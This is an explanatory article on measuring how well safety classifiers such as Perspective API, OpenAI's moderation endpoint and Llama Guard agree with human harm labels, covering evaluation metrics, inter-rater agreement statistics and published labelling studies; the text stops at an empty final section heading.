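# How well production safety classifiers agree with human judgments of harm

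## Safety classifiers, human labels and the measures used to compare them

A safety classifier is a model that scores or labels text or images as harmful or acceptable, often by category, such as hate, threats, sexual content or self-harm. Newspapers and forums run these classifiers on reader comments. Chatbot companies run them on user messages and chatbot replies, and researchers use them to estimate how much abuse appears on a platform. One such classifier, Perspective API, processed 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of its use in research.

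Developers test safety classifiers against human judgments because there is no physical standard for harm. They ask raters, usually paid outsiders or in-house specialists, whether each text in a sample is harmful. They then combine the answers into one reference label per text and count how often the classifier's output matches it. Precision, recall and the other figures in product documentation come from this comparison, so their meaning depends on how the raters worked and how much they agreed with one another.

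### Three classifiers

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, runs Perspective API and develops it with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team, according to Jigsaw's *Research* page. The service launched in 2017, is free and covers 18 languages. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives its closing date as December 31, 2026. A program sends Perspective a comment and the names of the attributes to score, and receives a number between 0 and 1 for each. The main attribute is toxicity, which Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a ...". Other attributes include insult, profanity, identity attack and threat. The model scores each comment without the surrounding thread and, according to Hartmann and colleagues, reads only the first 501 characters.

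Jigsaw's documentation, as reproduced by ModsysML, a moderation tool that connects to the service, says a score of 0.9 means that nine in ten people would consider the comment toxic. This interpretation follows from how the training data was labelled. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) also describes this process, in which between three and ten raters tagged each comment and the model was trained to predict the share who tagged it toxic. If six raters out of ten did so, the label was 0.6. Hartmann and colleagues disagree with Jigsaw's interpretation. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, a mix unlike any real comment section, and they argue that the score corresponds neither to agreement among raters nor to the severity of a comment.

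OpenAI's moderation endpoint, an address to which programs send requests, is also free and accepts text, images or both. OpenAI's developer guide lists thirteen categories, including harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence, several with a narrower subcategory such as hate that includes threats. For each category, the model returns a true-or-false verdict and a score between 0 and 1, which OpenAI describes as the model's confidence. It also returns a verdict on the input as a whole. Only six categories work on images without text, and the other seven return a score of 0. Developers can use the verdicts or set their own score thresholds. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model, and warns that rules based on particular scores may then need recalibration.

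Meta publishes Llama Guard's weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training, so anyone can download the classifier and run it on their own machines. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built the first version, described in *Llama Guard*, by further training a general language model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, to assess conversations. The input consists of a task (assess the user's messages, or assess the AI system's replies), a numbered list of harm categories, the conversation, and the required form of the answer. The model then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. The model card for a later version, Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, lists fourteen categories, including violent crimes, defamation and false information about elections, and that version reads images as well as text. Developers can rewrite the categories because they are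 part of the input, and Meta's prompt template has a slot for them. For a graded score, developers can use the probability that the model gives to "unsafe" as the first word of its answer.

Users of a classifier turn its scores into decisions by choosing a threshold and treating every text above it as harmful. By default, the comment software Talk warns a commenter whose text scores above 0.8 on Perspective and lets them rewrite it (The Coral Project, *Toxic Comments*). If the new version still scores above 0.8, Talk withholds it and sends it to a moderator, who sees the score when making the decision. Suitable thresholds vary by site. In documentation that ModsysML reproduces, Jigsaw suggests that a site with few moderators might publish everything below 0.9 and hold the rest for review, while a large team might read every comment and spend extra time on those between 0.3 and 0.7, where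 the model is uncertain.

Researchers also have to choose a threshold. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) used a random sample of tweets labelled by crowd workers and set the Perspective threshold at 0.531 because precision and recall balanced there on the tweets reserved for tuning. Hartmann and colleagues complain that many studies instead chose a value such as 0.7 ad hoc and often did not report it. Conversation AI, the project that released early access to Perspective, advised against automated moderation because the models make too many errors. OpenAI likewise tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy.

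### One comment from collection to test set

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017) described in unusual detail how they built a labelled dataset. Their project, a collaboration between Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation, studied personal attacks in editors' discussions on Wikipedia talk pages.

Researchers collected comments from Wikipedia discussion pages by comparing successive versions of each page, which let them include comments that were later deleted. After removing formatting and bot messages, they had 63 million comments, far too many to label. They drew a random sample of 37,611, but only about 1% were personal attacks, which left few examples for a model to learn from. So they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around the time of each block. About 17% of this second group were attacks. The share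 of harmful items in a test collection therefore depends partly on how its designers choose the sample, and it strongly affects some of the measures below.

The wording of the question put to raters affects both how much they agree and what their labels mean. Wulczyn and colleagues asked whether a comment contained a personal attack or harassment, with separate boxes for an attack on the recipient, an attack on a third party, a quoted attack and any other kind. They had tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one on which raters agreed most, so some of the agreement in the finished collection comes from the choice of question. Perspective's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions to raters required only one of the two. A rater who followed those instructions exactly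 would label a broader category than the public definition describes.

At least ten people then labelled the comment on Crowdflower, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They first had to pass a test of ten questions, and more test questions were mixed in with the real ones. Anyone whose accuracy on these fell below 70% lost access to the task. Such screening removes careless raters, but it can also remove careful raters whose threshold for an attack differs from the researchers', though here it removed only about 2% of the workforce. The team also discarded answers where one person had marked the same comment as both an attack and not an attack.

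If seven of the ten raters called the 2012 comment an attack, its vote share (the fraction of raters who call an item harmful) is 0.7, and its majority label (the verdict most raters gave) is "attack". Wulczyn and colleagues trained models on each kind of label and point out that the scores mean different things. A model trained on vote shares predicts the fraction of raters who would call a comment an attack, while a model trained on majority labels predicts the probability that more than half of them would. If each of ten raters independently has an 80% chance of calling a comment an attack, the vote-share model should give a score of about 0.8. The majority-label model should give about 0.97, because six or more of the ten raters would call the comment an attack 97% of the time. With a threshold of 0.9, only the majority-label model would flag the comment, even if both models had learned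 their task perfectly.

Finally, the researchers split the labelled comments at random in the ratio 3:1:1. They trained the model on the largest part, used the second (the development set) to compare versions of the model and pick a threshold, and held back the third as a test set. The test set gives a fairer measure of performance, because a model can memorise its training examples and a threshold can fit the quirks of the comments used to choose it. But the test comments come from the same pool as the rest and were labelled by the same raters, so a good result on them does not guarantee a good result on a different website or in a different period.

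Other datasets depart from this pattern in at least one step. For Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues started with prompts that people had written to provoke an AI system and had a Llama model generate replies. Meta's in-house red team, specialists in probing AI systems for failures, labeled the 13,997 pairs, a quarter of which were kept for evaluation. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of Perspective for which Jigsaw took comments from the service's live traffic, translated them into several languages and had raters label them. This produced 38 million records for training and 1.3 million for evaluation. In the calculations that follow, the reference label can be an expert's judgment, the majority vote of ten raters or the average of three raters' scores.

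### Scoring a classifier against reference labels

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 comments, 50 are harmful according to the reference labels. The classifier flags 60 comments at its chosen threshold, including 40 of those 50.

| | Harmful by reference label | Acceptable by reference label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

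Five measures follow from these counts:

- Precision is the share of flagged items that the reference label also calls harmful: 40 of 60, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of items harmful by the reference label that the classifier flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of items acceptable by the reference label that the classifier flags: 20 of 950, or 2.1%.
- Accuracy is the share of all items on which classifier and reference label match: 970 of 1,000, or 97%.
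- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.73.

Accuracy overstates how well a classifier performs when harm is rare. A program that flags nothing would be 95% accurate on this test set. F1 ignores the 930 harmless comments that were correctly left unflagged. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A program that flags all 1,000 comments has perfect recall and 5% precision, so the ordinary average is above 50%, but F1 is under 0.10. F1 gives equal weight to a missed threat and a wrongly flagged joke, which may not suit a suicide-prevention service or a debating forum.

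All five figures apply to a single threshold. At a lower threshold, the same classifier might flag 150 comments, 48 of them correctly, so recall would rise to 96% and precision would fall to 32%. If a higher threshold left only 25 comments flagged, 24 of them correctly, precision would be 96% and recall would fall to 48%. Two measures summarise performance across all thresholds.

ROC AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a random harmful item gets a higher score than a random acceptable one, with ties counting half. Scores that ignore the content get 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1. The 1,000 comments contain 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one harmful and one acceptable comment. The table shows that the classifier ranks 40 × 930 = 37,200 of these pairs correctly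 and 10 × 20 = 200 wrongly. In the other 10,100 pairs, both comments fall on the same side of the threshold, so their order depends on the exact scores, which the table doesn't give. The ROC AUC could therefore be anywhere between 0.78 and almost 1, and readers can't calculate it from a published precision and recall.

AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. Random scores get an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of harmful items in the test set, whereas their ROC AUC is about 0.5 regardless of that share. An AUPRC of 0.6 is therefore strong on a test set with 5% harmful items, where random scores would get about 0.05, but poor on one where half the items are harmful.

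Precision also changes with the share of harmful items. If the classifier had a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2.1% everywhere, about 28% of its flags would be right in a collection with 1% harmful comments, like the random Wikipedia sample. About 89% would be right where 17% of comments are harmful, as among those of blocked users. Recall, false-positive rate and ROC AUC would be the same in both collections, because each treats harmful and acceptable items separately. A precision figure is therefore a poor guide to how many wrong flags a moderator will see, unless it comes with the share of harmful items in the test set.

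A classifier with several categories also needs a rule for combining its category scores into an overall score. Inan and colleagues use the highest category score, so a text with 0.2 for hate and 0.7 for violence gets 0.7. Under this rule, flagging a harmful text is counted as correct even if the classifier names the wrong harm. Results for each category can be calculated in two ways. In one-versus-all scoring, a text that is harmful in some other way counts as a negative, so flagging it is an error. One-versus-benign scoring leaves such texts out, which, as Inan and colleagues note, can remove the hardest cases and make results look better than they are.

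### Measuring agreement between raters

The same kind of table can compare two people. For example, raters A and B might read the same 1,000 comments and flag 50 each, with 20 comments flagged by both.

| | B: harmful | B: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| A: acceptable | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which the classifier and the human label give the same verdict. Here they agree on 940 of 1,000 comments, or 94%, but 920 of those are comments that neither flagged. Of the 80 comments that at least one flagged, both flagged 20, or 25%.

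Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance. If A and B each flagged 5% of the comments blindly, both would flag a given comment with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and both would pass it with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so they would agree 90.5% of the time. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

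A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means the raters agree less often than expected by chance. Kappa also depends on how common harm is. If each rater had flagged 500 comments, with 470 on both lists, they would again have agreed on 94%, but chance would account for only 50% and kappa would be 0.88.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who both label every item. Fleiss' kappa extends this to larger panels, which may consist of different people for each item as long as the number of raters stays fixed. For each item, it uses the share of rater pairs that agree. When seven of ten raters call a comment harmful, 21 of the 45 pairs agree that it is harmful and 3 agree that it is acceptable, so 24 of 45, or 53%, agree. The observed agreement is the average of these shares over all items, and the expected agreement comes from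 the share of "harmful" labels pooled across all raters. For A and B, who flag equally often, Fleiss' kappa is again 0.37.

Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead: alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement. It can be used when ratings are missing or the number of raters varies by item, and it can treat a one-point difference on a five-point scale as a smaller disagreement than a difference between the extremes. Wulczyn and colleagues chose it because their raters had labelled overlapping but different sets of comments. In the example, alpha differs from kappa only in the fourth decimal place, because it includes a small correction for sample size.

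These formulas apply whether or not both parties are human. Cohen's kappa between the classifier in the first table and its reference labels is 0.71. Rater B can also be scored as a classifier, with A's verdicts as the reference labels. B then has 94% accuracy, 40% precision, 40% recall and an F1 of 0.40. A gets the same scores when the roles are swapped, so the scores alone don't show that B is bad at recognising harm.

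Majority labels hide this kind of disagreement. A comment that all ten raters voted harmful and one that only six did are both labeled harmful, and missing either lowers a classifier's recall by the same amount. A comment with four harmful votes out of ten is labeled acceptable, so flagging it counts as an error. Wulczyn and colleagues kept some of the lost information by also computing Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely the order of the comments by classifier score matches their order by share of harmful votes. The other measures, when computed from majority labels, don't distinguish a classifier that missed ten explicit threats from one that missed ten borderline comments, those with a vote share near one half. If the test set has 50 harmful comments, both classifiers have a recall of 80%.

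## How far people agree about what is harmful

Published measurements of how much people agree about harm range from barely above chance to almost perfect. Some of this variation reflects real differences between kinds of text and groups of raters, and the rest comes from how researchers picked the items and which measure they reported.

### Online comments

Wulczyn and colleagues had at least ten crowd workers judge whether each of their Wikipedia comments contained a personal attack. They measured a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, which they considered in line with other crowdsourced studies of abuse. Alpha discounts the agreement expected by chance, so it can be this low even when raters agree on most comments. If about 12% of all votes were "attack", close to the share of comments that a majority called attacks, two raters picked at random would agree on roughly 88% of comments, against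 79% by chance. Even so, most comments received at least one dissenting vote.

*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017) reports far higher agreement, 92%, for 24,802 tweets. The researchers searched Twitter for words from Hatebase, a list of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech. Workers on CrowdFlower, which supplied the 92% score, then labeled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. Most tweets had three raters and the rest had four to nine, according to *HateCheck* (2020), a suite of tests for hate speech classifiers.

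The individual votes show much less agreement. A majority of raters called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but all raters did so for only 1.3%, so at least one rater disagreed on roughly three quarters of the tweets with a hate speech majority. Raters agreed much more on the other two labels. A majority called 76% of tweets offensive, and all raters did so for 53%. For "neither", the shares were 16.6% and 11.8%. Raters were unanimous on about two thirds of all tweets. If every tweet had exactly three raters, two of them picked at random would have agreed about 77% of the time. Because three quarters of the tweets are offensive, they would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance, which puts kappa near 0.4. This rough estimate suggests that these raters agreed about as much as the Wikipedia raters did, although the tweet paper reports 92% agreement and the Wikipedia paper reports a chance-corrected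 score of 0.45.

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), five crowd workers judged whether each tweet was offensive. The researchers chose equal numbers of tweets from each level of agreement among a group of classifiers, so the sample contains many hard cases. All five raters agreed on about 43% of the tweets, and they split four to one on 29% and three to two on 28%. Overall, Fleiss' kappa was about 0.36.

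The raters in that study agreed more about acceptable tweets than about offensive ones:

| Majority label | All five agreed | Four to one | Three to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 26% | 33% | 41% |
| Not offensive | 50% | 28% | 23% |

Part of this gap is arithmetic, because the rarer label will usually have fewer unanimous items even if raters vote at random. The gap still matters for scoring classifiers, because recall depends entirely on the items labelled harmful, and two fifths of those labels here would have changed if one rater had voted differently.

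*HateDay* (2024) used 36 hired raters, three for each language or country. Each group labelled 20,000 randomly sampled tweets as hateful, offensive or neither, and all three raters agreed on 93.4% of them. The raters had detailed guidelines and had practised on batches of 100 posts until their alpha reached 0.7, so they were probably more consistent than ordinary crowd workers. Random sampling also raised the figure a great deal, because most ordinary tweets contain nothing that anyone would call hateful, and raters can agree on those without agreeing on what counts as hate speech. The alpha of 0.7 is a better guide to how well they agreed on difficult posts, although it was a target they had to meet before starting.

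Experienced moderators also disagree. Lucas, Alm and Bailey (2019), in *Understanding Human and Predictive Moderation of Online Science Discourse*, surveyed moderators and had them judge forum comments. The moderators worked in Reddit's science community (Lucas, 2019, *Understanding prediction of low-quality comments in online science discourse*), where their task was to maintain the standard of scientific discussion, so a comment they would remove need not be harmful. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, cite the study for a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 on comments that two moderators judged, and for disagreement on 29% of removed posts. *Venire* (2024), which proposes a system for sending disputed comments to a panel of moderators, cites it for a disagreement rate of 23%. The three numbers are consistent if the 23% covers all comments, the 29% covers those that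 at least one moderator would remove, and about 69% of all votes were for removal. If so, the sample had a higher share of bad comments than moderators normally see.

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined disputes in everyday moderation, using 4.3 million actions from the public logs of 24 subreddits, the separate communities that make up Reddit. A case counted as disputed if one moderator approved a post or comment and another removed it. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions. Nearly half of those actions were in cases involving a bot, often where a human reversed the bot's removal. Disputes among humans alone accounted for about 7% of all actions.

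These percentages can't be compared directly with a kappa. Nobody assigned a second moderator to each comment, so the logs omit every case where another moderator would have disagreed but never looked at the comment. The 24 communities also volunteered to publish their logs, and most deal with politics or other controversial subjects.

### Prompts and chatbot replies

Raters of chatbot conversations have to judge a reply in light of what the user asked, often against a long list of possible harms. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited unusually large panels for this task in *DICES Dataset*. Their conversations came from people trying to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In one set, 123 raters in the United States each judged the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations. The researchers dropped 19 raters for low-quality work, such as rushing or giving every conversation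 the same label, which left 104. A second set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in the United States and India.

Raters of the 350 conversations answered 16 questions covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy. A single "yes" made a rater's overall verdict "unsafe". About 60% of the overall verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Combining answers this way can raise measured agreement, because two raters who object to completely different things count as agreeing. It can also lower agreement, because one doubtful "yes" out of 16 answers is enough to make a rater's verdict differ from everyone else's.

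An in-house safety expert also labelled each of the 350 conversations, and a pool of five experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on only 4%. Each conversation had about a hundred votes, so a different sample of raters would change the majority only where the vote was close. The imbalance between the two kinds of disagreement suggests that the experts had a stricter standard or noticed things that most of the crowd missed. A classifier that reproduced the expert labels perfectly would match the crowd's majority label on only 66% of the conversations.

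*BeaverTails* (2023) describes a much larger collection with far fewer raters per item. Crowd workers checked pairs of a question and a chatbot's answer against 14 categories of harm. They could label a pair "safe" only if it posed no risk in any category (*Beyond the Safety Bundle*, 2024). In the larger version of the dataset, each pair has 3.34 ratings on average, and agreement on the safe-or-unsafe label was 81.68%. About 55% of the labels were "unsafe", so chance agreement would be about 51%. If that 81.68% is the share of rater pairs that agreed, kappa is about 0.63.

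Workers agreed much less when they chose the less harmful of two answers to the same question than when they judged whether an answer was safe. They chose the same answer 60.91% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

*CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a method for applying new safety policies without retraining a model, interprets the 81.68% agreement rate as a sign that many BeaverTails pairs are inherently borderline. That may be true, but the same rate could arise without any borderline pairs. Two raters would disagree about 18% of the time if every pair had a clear answer and each rater independently got it wrong one time in ten. They would disagree about as often if raters split evenly on 37% of the pairs and were unanimous on the rest. Telling these cases apart requires the votes on individual pairs.

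### Why three measures of the same ratings diverge

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) report three measures of agreement. They sent 726 prompts, written by specialists to provoke harmful replies, to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Alibaba. Raters scored each reply from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful") without knowing which model had written it. Seventeen raters scored replies from the first four models and 12 scored replies from their successors, for a total of 82,256 ratings.

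The table gives alpha and Gwet's AC2, another coefficient that corrects for chance. The last two columns give the share of ratings at the lowest level and the share that raters marked as a default refusal, a reply that simply declines to answer. The lowest level includes these refusals.

| Model | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 | Rated 1 | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 81% | 63% |
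| Qwen Omni | 67% | 0.91 | 0.87 | 66% | 40% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 60% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 61% | 31% |
| Pixtral 12B | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 | 38% | 2% |
| Pixtral Large | 46% | 0.62 | 0.78 | 45% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 0.36 | 0.96 | 81% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64% | 0.28 | 0.96 | 89% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 | 73% | under 1% |

By AC2, raters agreed most about the two Claude models. By alpha, those models are near the bottom.

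Exact agreement counts only identical scores, so it treats a 1 and a 2 the same as a 1 and a 5. Alpha corrects for chance. When nearly all the scores are 1, chance alone would produce little disagreement, so a few actual disagreements can lower alpha sharply.

AC2 gives partial credit for near misses, and its estimate of chance agreement falls as ratings become concentrated in one category, whereas kappa's rises. Raters A and B in the earlier example each flagged 5% of comments and agreed on 94%, which gave a kappa of 0.37. With two categories, Gwet's formula puts their chance agreement at 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%, compared with 90.5% under kappa, so their AC2 is 0.93.

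Both values are calculated correctly, but alpha and kappa are more useful for judging reference labels because they show whether raters can pick out the same harmful items. A high score on Gwet's AC2 for mostly harmless material isn't evidence that raters recognise the same harms. Two people who each flagged a random 5% of comments would get about 0.90 on AC2 and 0 on kappa.

The large share of low scores doesn't fully explain the pattern, though. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both received a 1 in about 81% of ratings, yet their alphas are 0.94 and 0.36 respectively. GPT-4o received a 4 or 5 in 9% of ratings, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received more 2s. This difference in spread makes the disagreement expected by chance, measured by squared distance, nearly twice as large for GPT-4o. But actual disagreement was about 6% of the chance level for GPT-4o and 64% for Claude Sonnet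 4.5, a tenfold difference, so raters must have been more divided over which of Claude's replies were harmful.

Ford and colleagues found that disagreements about the Claude models and GPT-5 were mostly between neighbouring scores. Such disagreements lower AC2 only slightly. Refusals may also be part of the explanation. The three models with the highest alphas refused most often, and a bare refusal is easy to score. A model that either refuses outright or gives a plainly harmful answer is easier to rate than one that answers carefully but includes something questionable. The paper's discussion attributes the highest refusal rates to the Claude models, but by its own counts GPT-4o refused far more often.

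Across all eight models, raters disagreed most often about whether a reply was a 1 or a 2, a small difference on a five-point scale. But if a developer turns the scores into a yes-or-no label by counting anything above 1 as harmful, each of these becomes a disagreement about whether the reply is harmful at all.

### Which harms people agree on

In *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification*, Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) compared agreement by category on comments from Civil Comments, a former commenting service for news sites. They calculated alpha for the original 2017 crowd raters and for a 2022 control group. They also recruited two expert panels to rate 50 comments. The six members of panel 1 had at least five years' experience with subjective labelling tasks, and the four members of panel 2 had one year.

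| Category | 2017 crowd | 2022 control group | Expert panel 1 | Expert panel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Profanity | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Insult | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Threat | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Identity attack | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.70 |

Profanity has the highest agreement in every column, which makes sense because raters can often identify it by looking for particular words. Dutta and colleagues call toxicity the most subjective attribute. That fits the experts' results on these five categories, but both crowds agreed even less about threats, possibly because threats are rare in ordinary comments, which makes a low alpha more likely. The experts' higher figures are hard to compare with the crowds' because they come from only 50 comments, which the researchers selected to cover different levels of disagreement.

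The experts also rated whether a comment would make them want to leave the discussion. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.28 in panel 1 and 0.20 in panel 2. Perspective's definition of toxicity includes a similar judgment, so Perspective is partly meant to predict something on which even experienced raters showed little agreement.

The Reddit logs show a comparable pattern in moderators' stated reasons, which Alipour and colleagues sorted by type of rule violation. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but about 5% of undisputed ones. Brigading, in which a group of users descends on a discussion together, and doxxing, the publication of someone's private details, were also more common among disputed cases, while spam, link-only posts and formatting errors were more common among undisputed ones. Alipour and colleagues suggest that disputes often arise where a user's intent is hard to read.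 That explanation fits doxxing less well, but it may also apply to the line between hate speech and merely offensive language in the 2017 Twitter study. Moderators gave usable reasons for only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments, so the breakdown may not represent the rest.

### Which datasets include individual votes

Researchers need raters' individual votes to recalculate agreement, identify borderline items or compare a classifier with a single rater. Wulczyn and colleagues published the individual votes from their study. The Civil Comments ratings from 2017 and 2022 are also public, and Dutta and colleagues released their experts' 500 ratings with written reasons.

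DICES has the most detailed records. Each row contains one rater's answers about one conversation, plus the rater's anonymous identifier, gender, age group and race or ethnicity. The same people rated all 350 conversations in the smaller set, so researchers can follow one person's judgments across all of them, or draw small panels at random and check how often a panel's majority matches the full group's.

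The smaller of the two BeaverTails versions has 30,207 question-answer pairs with one rater each, so readers can't tell whether a second person would have agreed. The larger version lists 333,963 labelled pairs, but only 99,734 are distinct, so it appears to keep each rater's label as a separate entry. Ford and colleagues released only sample data, so outsiders can't recalculate their coefficients for all eight models.

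## Perspective API compared with human raters

Perspective grew out of the Wikipedia study of personal attacks, which showed how well a classifier can do on comments like those it was trained on. Other researchers have since compared Perspective with people's judgments of tweets and forum posts, and have mostly found much weaker agreement.

### The Wikipedia classifier

Wulczyn and colleagues used their 115,737 labelled comments to train and test eight models. Attacks made up 0.9% of the random sample and 16.9% of the sample from blocked users. Each model's only input was the comment's text, split into either words and word pairs or runs of up to five characters. Half of the models used logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each piece of text and turns the total into a probability. The others were small neural networks, which can also learn from combinations of pieces. The researchers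 trained each design once on majority labels and once on vote shares, then scored both versions on the development data.

| Model | Text split into | Trained on | ROC AUC | Spearman correlation with vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Words | Majority label | 0.9462 | 0.532 |
| Logistic regression | Words | Vote share | 0.9555 | 0.652 |
| Logistic regression | Characters | Majority label | 0.9618 | 0.592 |
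| Logistic regression | Characters | Vote share | 0.9624 | 0.667 |
| Neural network | Words | Majority label | 0.9525 | 0.561 |
| Neural network | Words | Vote share | 0.9615 | 0.663 |
| Neural network | Characters | Majority label | 0.9590 | 0.588 |
| Neural network | Characters | Vote share | 0.9659 | 0.682 |

The best model gave a random attack a higher score than a random non-attack about 97% of the time, which is a ROC AUC of about 0.97. Its Spearman correlation was only 0.68 because that measure also depends on the order among attacks and among non-attacks. For example, suppose four comments received 0, 3, 6 and 10 "attack" votes from ten raters, and a model ranked them 6, 10, 0, 3 from most to least likely to be an attack. Both majority attacks are above both non-attacks, so the ROC AUC is 1. But the order within each pair is wrong, so the Spearman correlation is 0.6.

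Vote shares also vary by chance. If each rater has a 10% chance of calling a certain comment an attack, ten raters will produce no such votes 35% of the time, one vote 39% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. A model can't predict this variation, which lowers its Spearman correlation but barely affects its ROC AUC, since a majority would rarely call this comment an attack. Even ten people pooled together predict vote shares imperfectly. On 8,000 comments with 20 ratings each, the pooled votes of ten raters had a correlation of only 0.71 with the vote share among the other ten, although their ROC AUC was 0.985. The classifier's correlation on these comments was 0.66, and the researchers concluded from this comparison that it was as good as three crowd workers.

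Training on vote shares improved both measures for every model design. The Spearman correlation rose by 0.07 to 0.12, which is unsurprising because it compares predictions with vote shares. ROC AUC rose by up to 0.009 even though it depends only on the majority label, likely because vote shares indicate which examples are doubtful. Models that used characters did better than those that used words in every comparison, and Wulczyn and colleagues suspect that character models handle misspelled insults better.

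### What accuracy hides

The best model's performance looks less impressive when it is used to classify ordinary comments. Wulczyn and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.425, which gave precision and recall of 0.63 each and a false-positive rate of 0.0034 on the random sample. In 100,000 random comments, about 900 would be attacks. The classifier would find roughly 570 of them, miss 330 and wrongly flag about 340 other comments.

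The classifier's accuracy would be 99.3%, barely above the 99.1% that a program would get by flagging nothing, and its F1 is only 0.63. These figures are consistent with the high ROC AUC because non-attacks outnumber attacks by about 110 to one in the random sample. At that ratio, wrongly flagging one in 300 non-attacks makes more than a third of all flags wrong.

The recall of 0.63 is also fairly imprecise. If the researchers split the random sample 3:1:1, as they did the whole collection, the development and test parts together contained only about 135 attacks. Recall could easily be eight percentage points higher or lower in another sample of that size.

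A classifier with this many errors can still estimate how common attacks are. Wulczyn and colleagues used the development data to choose a threshold at which missed attacks and false alarms are roughly equal in number, so the total number of flags is close to the true number of attacks. On the test data, the resulting estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval of the rate that raters found. The researchers also compared the two rates by year, by how long commenters had been active and by whether commenters had logged in, since errors that cancel out overall may not do so within each group.

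Individual errors matter again when researchers want to know what happened after an attack. For 11.3% of the comments that the classifier flagged, moderators warned or blocked the commenter within the following week. Wulczyn and colleagues divided this by the precision of 0.63 to estimate that 17.9% of real attacks led to a sanction. The correction assumes that moderators sanctioned nobody whose comment was wrongly flagged. If they sometimes did, perhaps for other behaviour, the true figure is lower.

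### From personal attacks to toxicity

Perspective's main score is for toxicity, a broader category than personal attacks. According to Jigsaw, about 5,000 crowd workers rated some 160,000 Wikipedia comments for toxicity, and another public dataset contains about 2 million rated comments from Civil Comments. Jigsaw later moved the service to Charformer, a multilingual model that also handles emoji and mixed-language comments better. The 2017 models' scores therefore can't be taken as Perspective's.

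Jigsaw defines a toxic comment partly as one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion, so raters who follow this definition have to predict how other people will behave. Hartmann and colleagues argue that toxic comments often don't drive people away. They cite an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. They also point out that toxic conversations on Twitter tend to attract more replies than others.

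This evidence doesn't refute the definition, because a comment can attract many people to a discussion and still drive out the person it insults. It does mean that agreement with raters shows only whether Perspective matches people's opinions about a comment. None of the comparisons below test whether anyone would leave the discussion.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 83 that mainly test it. They see a problem with the reference labels in most of these tests. If the labels are for hate speech or offensive language, poor performance may only show that these differ from toxicity. If the labels are for toxicity, they usually come from the same labelling scheme as Perspective's training data, so good performance shows that the model learned the scheme but not that the scheme measures toxicity well.

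### Perspective and individual raters

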